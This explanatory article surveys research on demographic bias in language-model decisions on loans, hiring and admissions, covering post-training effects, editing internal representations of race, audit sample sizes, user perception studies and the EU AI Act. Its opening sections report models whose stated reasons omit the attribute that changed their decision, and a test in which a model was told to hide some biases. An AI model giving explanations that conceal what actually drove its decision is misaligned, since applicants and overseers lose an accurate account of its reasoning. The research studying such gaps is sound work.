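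Two versions of one loan application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, saying the applicant's debts were too high for the income, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither answer mentioned religion. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 points more often, a difference of about 92 loans. If the decision had changed in 350 pairs, for example, 221 would have gone one way and 129 the other. The test statistic would be 24.2, and a fair coin would produce a split that uneven about once in a million tries. Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the answers where the decision changed, well under the 30% limit. The exact limit matters little, because models tend to cite a factor either very often or hardly at all.

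Earlier studies tested only attributes the researchers had thought of. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read 30 applications per task and propose attributes that might matter, then tested each proposal on many more applications. They used a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of proposals. To check the method, they instructed a model to be biased in specific ways, telling it to hide some biases and state others. The method found 85% of the biases the model was told to hide and correctly excluded all those it was told to state.

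Across seven models, most effects in hiring were between 3 and 5 points. In loans they ranged from 1.5 to 6 points, and in university admissions from about 2.5 to 6. Some involved attributes that few auditors would have tested. Two of Google's Gemma models approved loans 3.3 and 4.4 points more often when the application had a formal tone. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, selected Spanish speakers for interviews 4 points more often for a software job whose description didn't mention languages.

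Grok 4.1 Fast had the fewest unverbalized biases. The method found 30 in the other six models, but 27 of those did not count for Grok. For 17, the effect was not significant, and for the other 10, Grok mentioned the attribute too often for the bias to count as unverbalized. Grok discussed people's backgrounds unusually openly, mentioning one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Sometimes it noted a loan applicant's background and called it irrelevant. That counts as citing the factor under the definition, even if the factor changed the decision, so a model with few unverbalized biases is not necessarily fair.

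### Which groups the gaps favour

Most of these gaps are the opposite of what people usually expect. Every gender gap that Arcuschin and colleagues found favoured women, and every racial or ethnic gap favoured the minority group. The gaps that Karvonen and Marks found favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except for a Black-sounding or White-sounding name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back White names 2.1 percentage points more often, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap in a field experiment with large American employers. It also favoured men by 1.9 points. None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March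 2026, showed no clear gap on race or gender. However, the comparison between older and newer models relies on only one model from before 2024.

Age is not the whole explanation. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tested two small open assistants, both from 2024, on short invented profiles. Google's Gemma 2B favoured White and Asian applicants, and its university admission rate was about 15 percentage points higher for White applicants than for Black ones. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B favoured Asian and Latino applicants, and its hiring rate was over 25 points higher for Asian applicants than for White ones. Both gaps are several times larger than most gaps in the bigger models.

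The direction of the bias can also depend on the question. The models in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) rated women as better qualified than otherwise identical men and were up to three times as likely to hire them, yet recommended paying them less, by about 11 cents on the dollar in some models. GPT-4 steered Black candidates towards the secretary's job in the test by Bai and colleagues, but later models favour Black names when they decide on one application at a time.

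These results suggest that a model's output does not simply reflect its training text. A model that had learned employers' past behaviour would favour White names, as GPT-3.5 did. Most later models do not, but they still pair words according to old stereotypes. One possible explanation is that post-training strongly changed decisions that resemble familiar cases of discrimination and left other associations in place. In the formula for ratings, the score difference would then be large for a yes-or-no decision about a candidate called Lakisha and close to zero for a question about who should lead which workshop.

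### What is known about the cause

Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' post-training first overcorrected the bias and later became more precise. This is plausible but untested, since the 14 models they compared also differ in size and pre-training data. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured female candidates for jobs at a Japanese company, even when the prompt told them to ignore names and gender. The effect tended to be stronger in Western commercial models with extensive post-training, and weaker but still present in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The study's design can't show why the effect varied.

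Karvonen and Marks tested whether phrases praising diversity in Meta's description of its culture had influenced the models. When they deleted those phrases, the gaps stayed about the same size.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested this more directly by comparing ten open models before and after post-training. Each model chose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. On average, post-training shifted the choices towards Black and female applicants by only 1.1 to 1.5 points, and a few models accounted for much of this. Gemma 3 went from favouring White applicants by 7.1 points to almost no gap, and IBM's Granite 4 changed by a similar amount. Without those two, the average shift on race was close to zero, so any average preference between Black and White applicants in the other eight models was already there before post-training.

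This supports the post-training explanation less strongly than *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* did, which found larger demographic effects in finished assistants. Pre-training text may also have changed, since writing by earlier assistants could pass their preferences to a new model before any rater sees it.

Bone and colleagues found the clearest effect on age, which developers have had less public pressure to correct. Post-training reduced older applicants' chances relative to younger ones by 3.6 points on average, with reductions in eight of the ten models. Granite 4 had no age gap before post-training and a 10-point gap afterwards. The researchers examined intermediate versions of Olmo 3 and traced most of its shift to the stage in which the model learns from example answers. That stage also did the most to improve how well the model chose applicants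 on skills and experience, so a developer can't simply skip it.

Post-training also made the models agree with each other more, mainly because they all became better at matching skills to jobs. As a result, the share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models would usually reject rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, this share was 20.1% for applicants aged 45 to 58 and 14.5% for those aged 22 to 35. An older applicant rejected by one employer's model would therefore be more likely to be rejected by other employers' models too.

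A better test of the cause would start from one pre-trained model and post-train several copies, changing only the examples and ratings that concern race, gender or age. None of these studies did that, and the companies behind the largest models don't publish the data outsiders would need to do it.

### Editing the model's internal state

Telling a model to be fair, as an employer might first try, can increase its bias. When Nguyen and Tan added the sentence "Do not discriminate against applicants based on race, gender, or religion" to their hiring prompt, their measure of racial disparity more than doubled for Gemma, from 8.6 to 20.3. Stronger wording made Gemma reject everyone, which treated applicants equally but made the model useless for hiring.

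A developer with access to a model's internal numbers can try to remove the information about race instead. Karvonen and Marks ran a model on invented scenarios that differed only in the person's race, and averaged its internal state for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, **u**, along which the model's state changes with race. At every layer and every word, they then replaced the state **v** with

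**v′** = **v** − (⟨**v**, **u**⟩ − *b*) **u**.

Here ⟨**v**, **u**⟩ is the state's position along the direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. If Black names averaged 1 and White names 3, every applicant's position would move to 2, and the rest of the state would not change. They did the same for gender.

In four open models, the edit reduced gaps of up to 11 points to less than 2.5 in every setting and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only hint of race was membership in an alumni network at a historically Black or mostly White college, a proxy that deleting names would not have removed. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, with the largest loss in the smaller of two Gemma 3 models.

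Nguyen and Tan had less success with a related method. They searched Gemma's internal state for 500 directions, out of 2,048, that represented race, and replaced each applicant's values along them with the average over many applicants. This cut the disparity by 37% to 57%. The directions they found for university admissions also helped with hiring, but the edit could fail when they changed the format of the admissions prompt or stated the applicant's race outright. In Llama, the directions transferred even less well between tasks.

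The edit by Karvonen and Marks held up better across prompts, but they tested it only on Black and White candidates and on men and women. A developer would first have to discover that age or a formal tone mattered, then find a separate direction for it. Employers who use a commercial assistant over the internet can't make such edits.

Erasing race may also have a drawback that hiring tests don't measure. Sun and colleagues reduced stereotyped pairings by instead strengthening Llama's representation of race, so that its restraint on stereotyping took effect. A model that can no longer represent race might make fairer decisions about résumés but fail to recognise a racial stereotype in an ambiguous sentence. Neither team tried both edits on the same model.

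## Can users notice the bias themselves?

Someone who asks a chatbot for a story about a nurse and gets one about a woman has little reason to suspect bias. Talukdar and Salmani (2026), in *AI, Bias, and Inclusion*, had GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, write 360 short stories about people in nine occupations. The nurse was a woman in 36 of 40 stories, and the construction worker was a man in 38 of 40. Each story is plausible on its own, so a user would have to read many of them to notice the pattern.

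A rejected loan applicant has even less evidence of bias, because they see one decision and can't see what the model would have decided if a single detail had been different. The model's stated reasons may not help, since they often leave out a factor that changed the decision.

Users can notice a bias if it is large enough. If someone had asked the version of Gemini that Balestri tested to generate ten pictures of "a person", nine or ten of them would usually have shown women. But most of the gaps researchers have found in loan and hiring decisions are only a few percentage points.

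### How many cases it takes

Suppose a model accepts applicants with one kind of name 4 percentage points more often than identical applicants with another. A tester can look for this gap as Gao and colleagues did, with pairs of applications that differ only in the name. The number of pairs the tester needs is

*N* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² (*d* − δ²) / δ².

Here δ is the gap, 0.04, and *d* is the share of pairs in which the two decisions differ. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses an equivalent formula to compare two models on the same questions.

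| Pairs with different decisions | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 4% (all favouring the same name) | about 190 |
| 10% (7% one way, 3% the other) | about 480 |
| 20% (12% one way, 8% the other) | about 970 |

In the middle case, someone who tried only 20 pairs would expect to see different decisions within about two of them. Even if both pairs favoured the same name, that would happen half the time by chance.

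The calculation assumes that the tester already suspects that names matter, that the pairs are independent, and that the model always gives the same answer to the same application. A tester who checked 20 attributes, and tightened the false-alarm limit for each one to compensate, would need about 920 pairs instead of 480. If the model's answers vary at random, the tester must use more pairs or repeat each question. In an invented example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), asking two models each of 198 questions ten times instead of once cuts the smallest detectable difference between them from 13.2 points to 7.5.

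An employer who only sees the model's decisions on real applicants needs far more cases, because no two applicants are identical. If the model accepts 52% of one group and 48% of the other, the employer needs about 2,450 applicants from each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the difference might come from the applicants' qualifications.

### Looking at the training data

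Users might notice the bias more often if they could see the training data. Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar tested this in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (*Media Psychology*, 2025). They built 12 versions of a prototype that was supposed to recognise emotions from facial expressions. In each of three online experiments, with 769 participants in total, they asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally.

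In the first experiment, the happy faces in the training data were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. In the second, some participants saw only white faces in both categories. These are two of the skews described earlier, a lopsided pairing and a shortage of examples. Most participants in both experiments were white.

For the third experiment, the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants and gave them one of five sets of training pictures:

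- happy white faces and sad Black faces
- happy Black faces and sad white faces
- only white faces
- only Black faces
- a set in which race and emotion were unrelated

Most participants in all three experiments noticed no bias, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. Sundar said they missed the link between race and emotion "even when it was staring them in the face". Most began to see bias only when the system performed unevenly, for example by misreading Black people's expressions but reading white people's correctly. Chen said that people who saw such mistakes ignored the training data and judged the system by its results.

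In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than white ones to identify the bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. People may be quicker to notice a pattern that portrays their own group badly. If so, a company that shows its data to mostly white testers could miss problems that other users would see.

The researchers asked how the system treated racial groups, so some participants may have noticed the pattern in the pictures without realising that a model would learn it. Sundar thinks they missed the pattern itself. Either way, they did not recognise the bias from seeing the pictures.

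Judging a system by its mistakes works reasonably well for facial expressions, because anyone can see whether a person is smiling. It works much less well for a hiring model, because an employer who never interviews rejected applicants doesn't find out which rejections were mistakes.

### Does disclosure warn or reassure?

In an experiment with 597 people, *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) found that signs of racial diversity in a system's training data, or among the people who labelled it, raised participants' expectations of fairness and their trust in the system. The experiment was also designed to explore whether such signs could make people overlook racially biased performance.

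Another experiment suggests that reassuring information can have some of that effect. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed 430 people a sample of labelled faces in which all or only half of the labels were correct. Some participants then saw the system classify two white and two Black faces. In the biased version, it got both white faces right and both Black faces wrong.

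Participants who saw the biased version rated the system's racial bias at 4.07 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint. Four faces are weak evidence of bias, so this rating seems reasonable. If a system made two mistakes at random among the four, both would fall on the Black faces one time in six.

The correct labels made the training data seem much more credible. For people who saw the biased results, this credibility no longer increased their belief in the system's competence, but it still increased their willingness to follow its advice by about 1.4 to 1.8 points on a seven-point scale. Accurate labels are also no evidence of racial balance, since every face in a dataset of only white people can be labeled correctly.

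Users may trust a system less when they are told outright about problems in its training data. *Does Transparency About Training Data Change How Users Trust AI?* describes a 2021 study in which Ariful Islam Anik and Andrea Bunt showed 27 people explanations of four systems, including one for bail decisions and one for speech recognition. Two of the explanations described balanced data, while the other two revealed problems such as demographic imbalances and high error rates. Participants trusted the two systems with these problems significantly less and considered them less fair. The sample was small, and a third of the participants were experts in machine learning.

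These participants read a description of the flaws, whereas those in the emotion experiments had to work them out from pictures. The wording of a disclosure therefore probably matters a great deal. A company that writes its own disclosure has more reason to mention diverse data than to report a high error rate for one group.

### Knowing about bias in general

Many users know that AI can be biased. Talukdar and Salmani surveyed 100 students at Mount Royal University in Calgary in early 2026, and 89% agreed that AI algorithms can be biased. Only 41% said they had personally experienced bias from an AI system. Another 37% were unsure, 17% said they had not, and 5% preferred not to answer.

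The sample is too narrow to represent the public. All the students attended one university, 71 were men, and 95 were under 30. Fifteen failed a question that checked whether they were paying attention, but the researchers kept their answers. Nobody checked the encounters that students reported, so the 41% may include mistaken suspicions. It also leaves out any bias that students didn't notice. A large share of students were unsure, as one would expect if people see only their own conversations.

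One student did have clear evidence. After the student described symptoms of acne, ChatGPT replied with the words "As you are a Black male", although the student had never mentioned race. If the model had changed its advice based on the same assumption without stating it, the student would have had nothing to notice.

A warning during use can raise awareness further. Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems* (2026) describes an image generator that comments on a user's request before generating an image. If someone asks for beautiful girls in a forest, it warns that the request defines female beauty by appearance and suggests "enchanting individuals" instead. In one case it flagged a request for a cute toad. In an experiment with 344 people, those who received this coaching reported more awareness of algorithmic bias than those who didn't,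 but they also found the program more frustrating.

The coaching responds to the user's words, and some participants complained that the pictures were still biased after the warning. The experiment measured what people said about their awareness and skills, so it doesn't show whether they got better at recognising a biased picture.

### Living with a skewed adviser

General suspicion can also lead users to reject correct advice, because a biased model is often right. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people in the United Kingdom to diagnose invented patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants read a list of symptoms, chose a disease, saw a model's advice, and could then change their answer. They each judged 60 patients with a model trained on equal numbers of all three diseases, and 60 with a model whose training data were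 about 90% dengue cases. The researchers chose patients so that each model's advice was right exactly half the time.

| | Balanced model | Skewed model |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the model's answer when they were wrong and it was right | 55% | 12% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the model was wrong | 58% | 75% |

Participants relied less on the skewed model even though nobody had told them about its training data, so they evidently noticed something was wrong. This is unsurprising, because they had 60 comparable cases to judge from and the skew was very large. But they could not tell when the model was right, and they rejected its good advice along with the bad.

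The skewed model still influenced them. Its advice doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold, compared with the balanced model's advice. Their first guesses, made before they saw any advice, also moved towards dengue as they worked through the patients, whereas with the balanced model those guesses moved away from it.

The researchers connect this drift to base rate neglect, people's tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. The instructions said dengue was very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe. Before any advice, participants chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold. Von Felten and colleagues see little neglect in this, because participants did choose dengue less often. But anyone who gave the six cases proper weight would hardly ever have chosen dengue, so participants may have been neglecting the base rate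 from the start, and the skewed model then made the neglect worse. The study can't rule out other explanations, such as anchoring, in which people stay close to a figure or answer they have just seen.

A confidence figure beside each answer might help users decide which advice to doubt. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) tested whether people learn from such figures. 300 novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They practised on 100 pictures with the correct answers, then judged 100 more and saw the predictions of a network that was right about 94% of the time. Finally, they took a test without any help.

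One group saw the network's original probabilities, which were more cautious than its accuracy justified. Another saw probabilities that the researchers had rescaled to match the network's accuracy, and a third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast". Only the first group became better calibrated, and its average calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Accuracy rose by about 3 or 4 points in all three groups.

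The people who improved became less certain in general, which helped because nearly everyone started out overconfident. They did not become noticeably better at telling which cells deserved more doubt. The network was not biased against any group, and the participants were beginners with one session of practice. But if people mostly pick up a model's overall level of certainty, a confidence display is a poor way to warn them about a small group. In the earlier example with 950 majority cases and 50 minority cases, users would learn to be about 90% sure of both.

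Evidence from hiring is mixed. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI advice that favoured some races. They followed even moderately biased advice up to 90% of the time, though that figure includes cases in which they might have made the same choice without the advice.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared lists of candidates on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters searching alone produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and the fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates. Doing their own search, rather than only approving or rejecting the AI's suggestions, may have protected them from a skew in those suggestions.

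### Who receives the warning

If users can rarely detect a bias from their own cases, someone with more information has to warn them. Most existing kinds of warning go to people other than the user.

Von Felten and colleagues suggest documenting datasets with datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and six colleagues proposed. A datasheet records why and how someone collected a dataset, what it contains, and what uses they recommend. A model card is a similar document for a trained model. These documents mainly help developers choosing a dataset or a model. A developer who read that 90% of a disease dataset was dengue could correct the balance before training. A patient using the finished program would probably never see the datasheet.

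A datasheet also can't describe an imbalance in a feature that nobody labelled, such as the children in the pictures of cooking. Showing users the whole datasheet may not help much either. Von Felten and colleagues warn that too much information can make decisions worse.

**Accuracy by group.** Separate accuracy figures for each group reveal bias more directly, as the audits of face classifiers showed. A hospital or an employer can use them to decide which cases need a second opinion, if the supplier publishes them and the buyer passes them on to staff. The figures are only reliable if the labels are correct. The health program would have looked accurate for both Black and white patients because its labels were costs rather than medical need.

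Bias against small groups is also hard to confirm. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that a group of only a few people may provide no conclusive evidence of bias, however large the disparity. For example, if a model rejects 80% of all applicants, it would reject all 13 members of a group by chance 5.5% of the time, which does not meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

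A developer can use the figures for each group to show a warning with the answer, for instance by setting each group its own threshold for when to list a second possible label. Few of the other warnings reach users when they are making a decision.

Outside auditors can run the hundreds of comparisons that a single user can't, and they don't need to see the training data. They can reduce the work by choosing each query for what it would reveal. In a test on hate-speech detection, *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) used this approach to estimate the gap between groups to within 2 points with an average of 144 to 256 queries, while ordinary sampling took several thousand.

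*Same Model, Different People* (2026) repeated fairness audits of the same models under different numerical settings, such as the precision of the computer's arithmetic. For 17 pass-or-fail verdicts, the margin of sampling error included the 5-point limit, and 6 of those verdicts changed with the settings. None of the 43 clearer verdicts changed. An auditor who publishes only "pass" therefore doesn't tell buyers whether the result was so close to the limit that different settings could reverse it, which they need to know.

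The company that commissions an audit often decides who sees it. *Invisible Filters* (2025) cites a 2020 review of commercial hiring tools by Raghavan and colleagues, which found that vendors often failed to disclose meaningful technical documentation and offered no evidence that their tools had become fairer. Public audits reach more people and can pressure companies to change, as the audits of face classifiers seem to have done. But an audit measures a rate across many cases, so an applicant can't learn from it whether the model would have accepted the same application under a different name.

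Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the data behind high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and lending, to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A chatbot that writes children's stories is not a high-risk system, so Article 10 would not cover the missing female animals.

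The company that builds the system carries out the Article 10 check for bias and must keep technical documentation that the authorities can inspect. Under Article 13, the employer or bank that uses the system receives instructions, which should include the system's performance for specific groups where appropriate. Article 26 requires the employer or bank to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, but does not require it to tell them what the bias check found.

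Article 86 also lets people ask for an explanation of some decisions that seriously affect them. An applicant could learn what part the system played in the rejection and the main reasons for it. The applicant would still need to see other applicants' cases to find out whether the system treats similar applicants differently.
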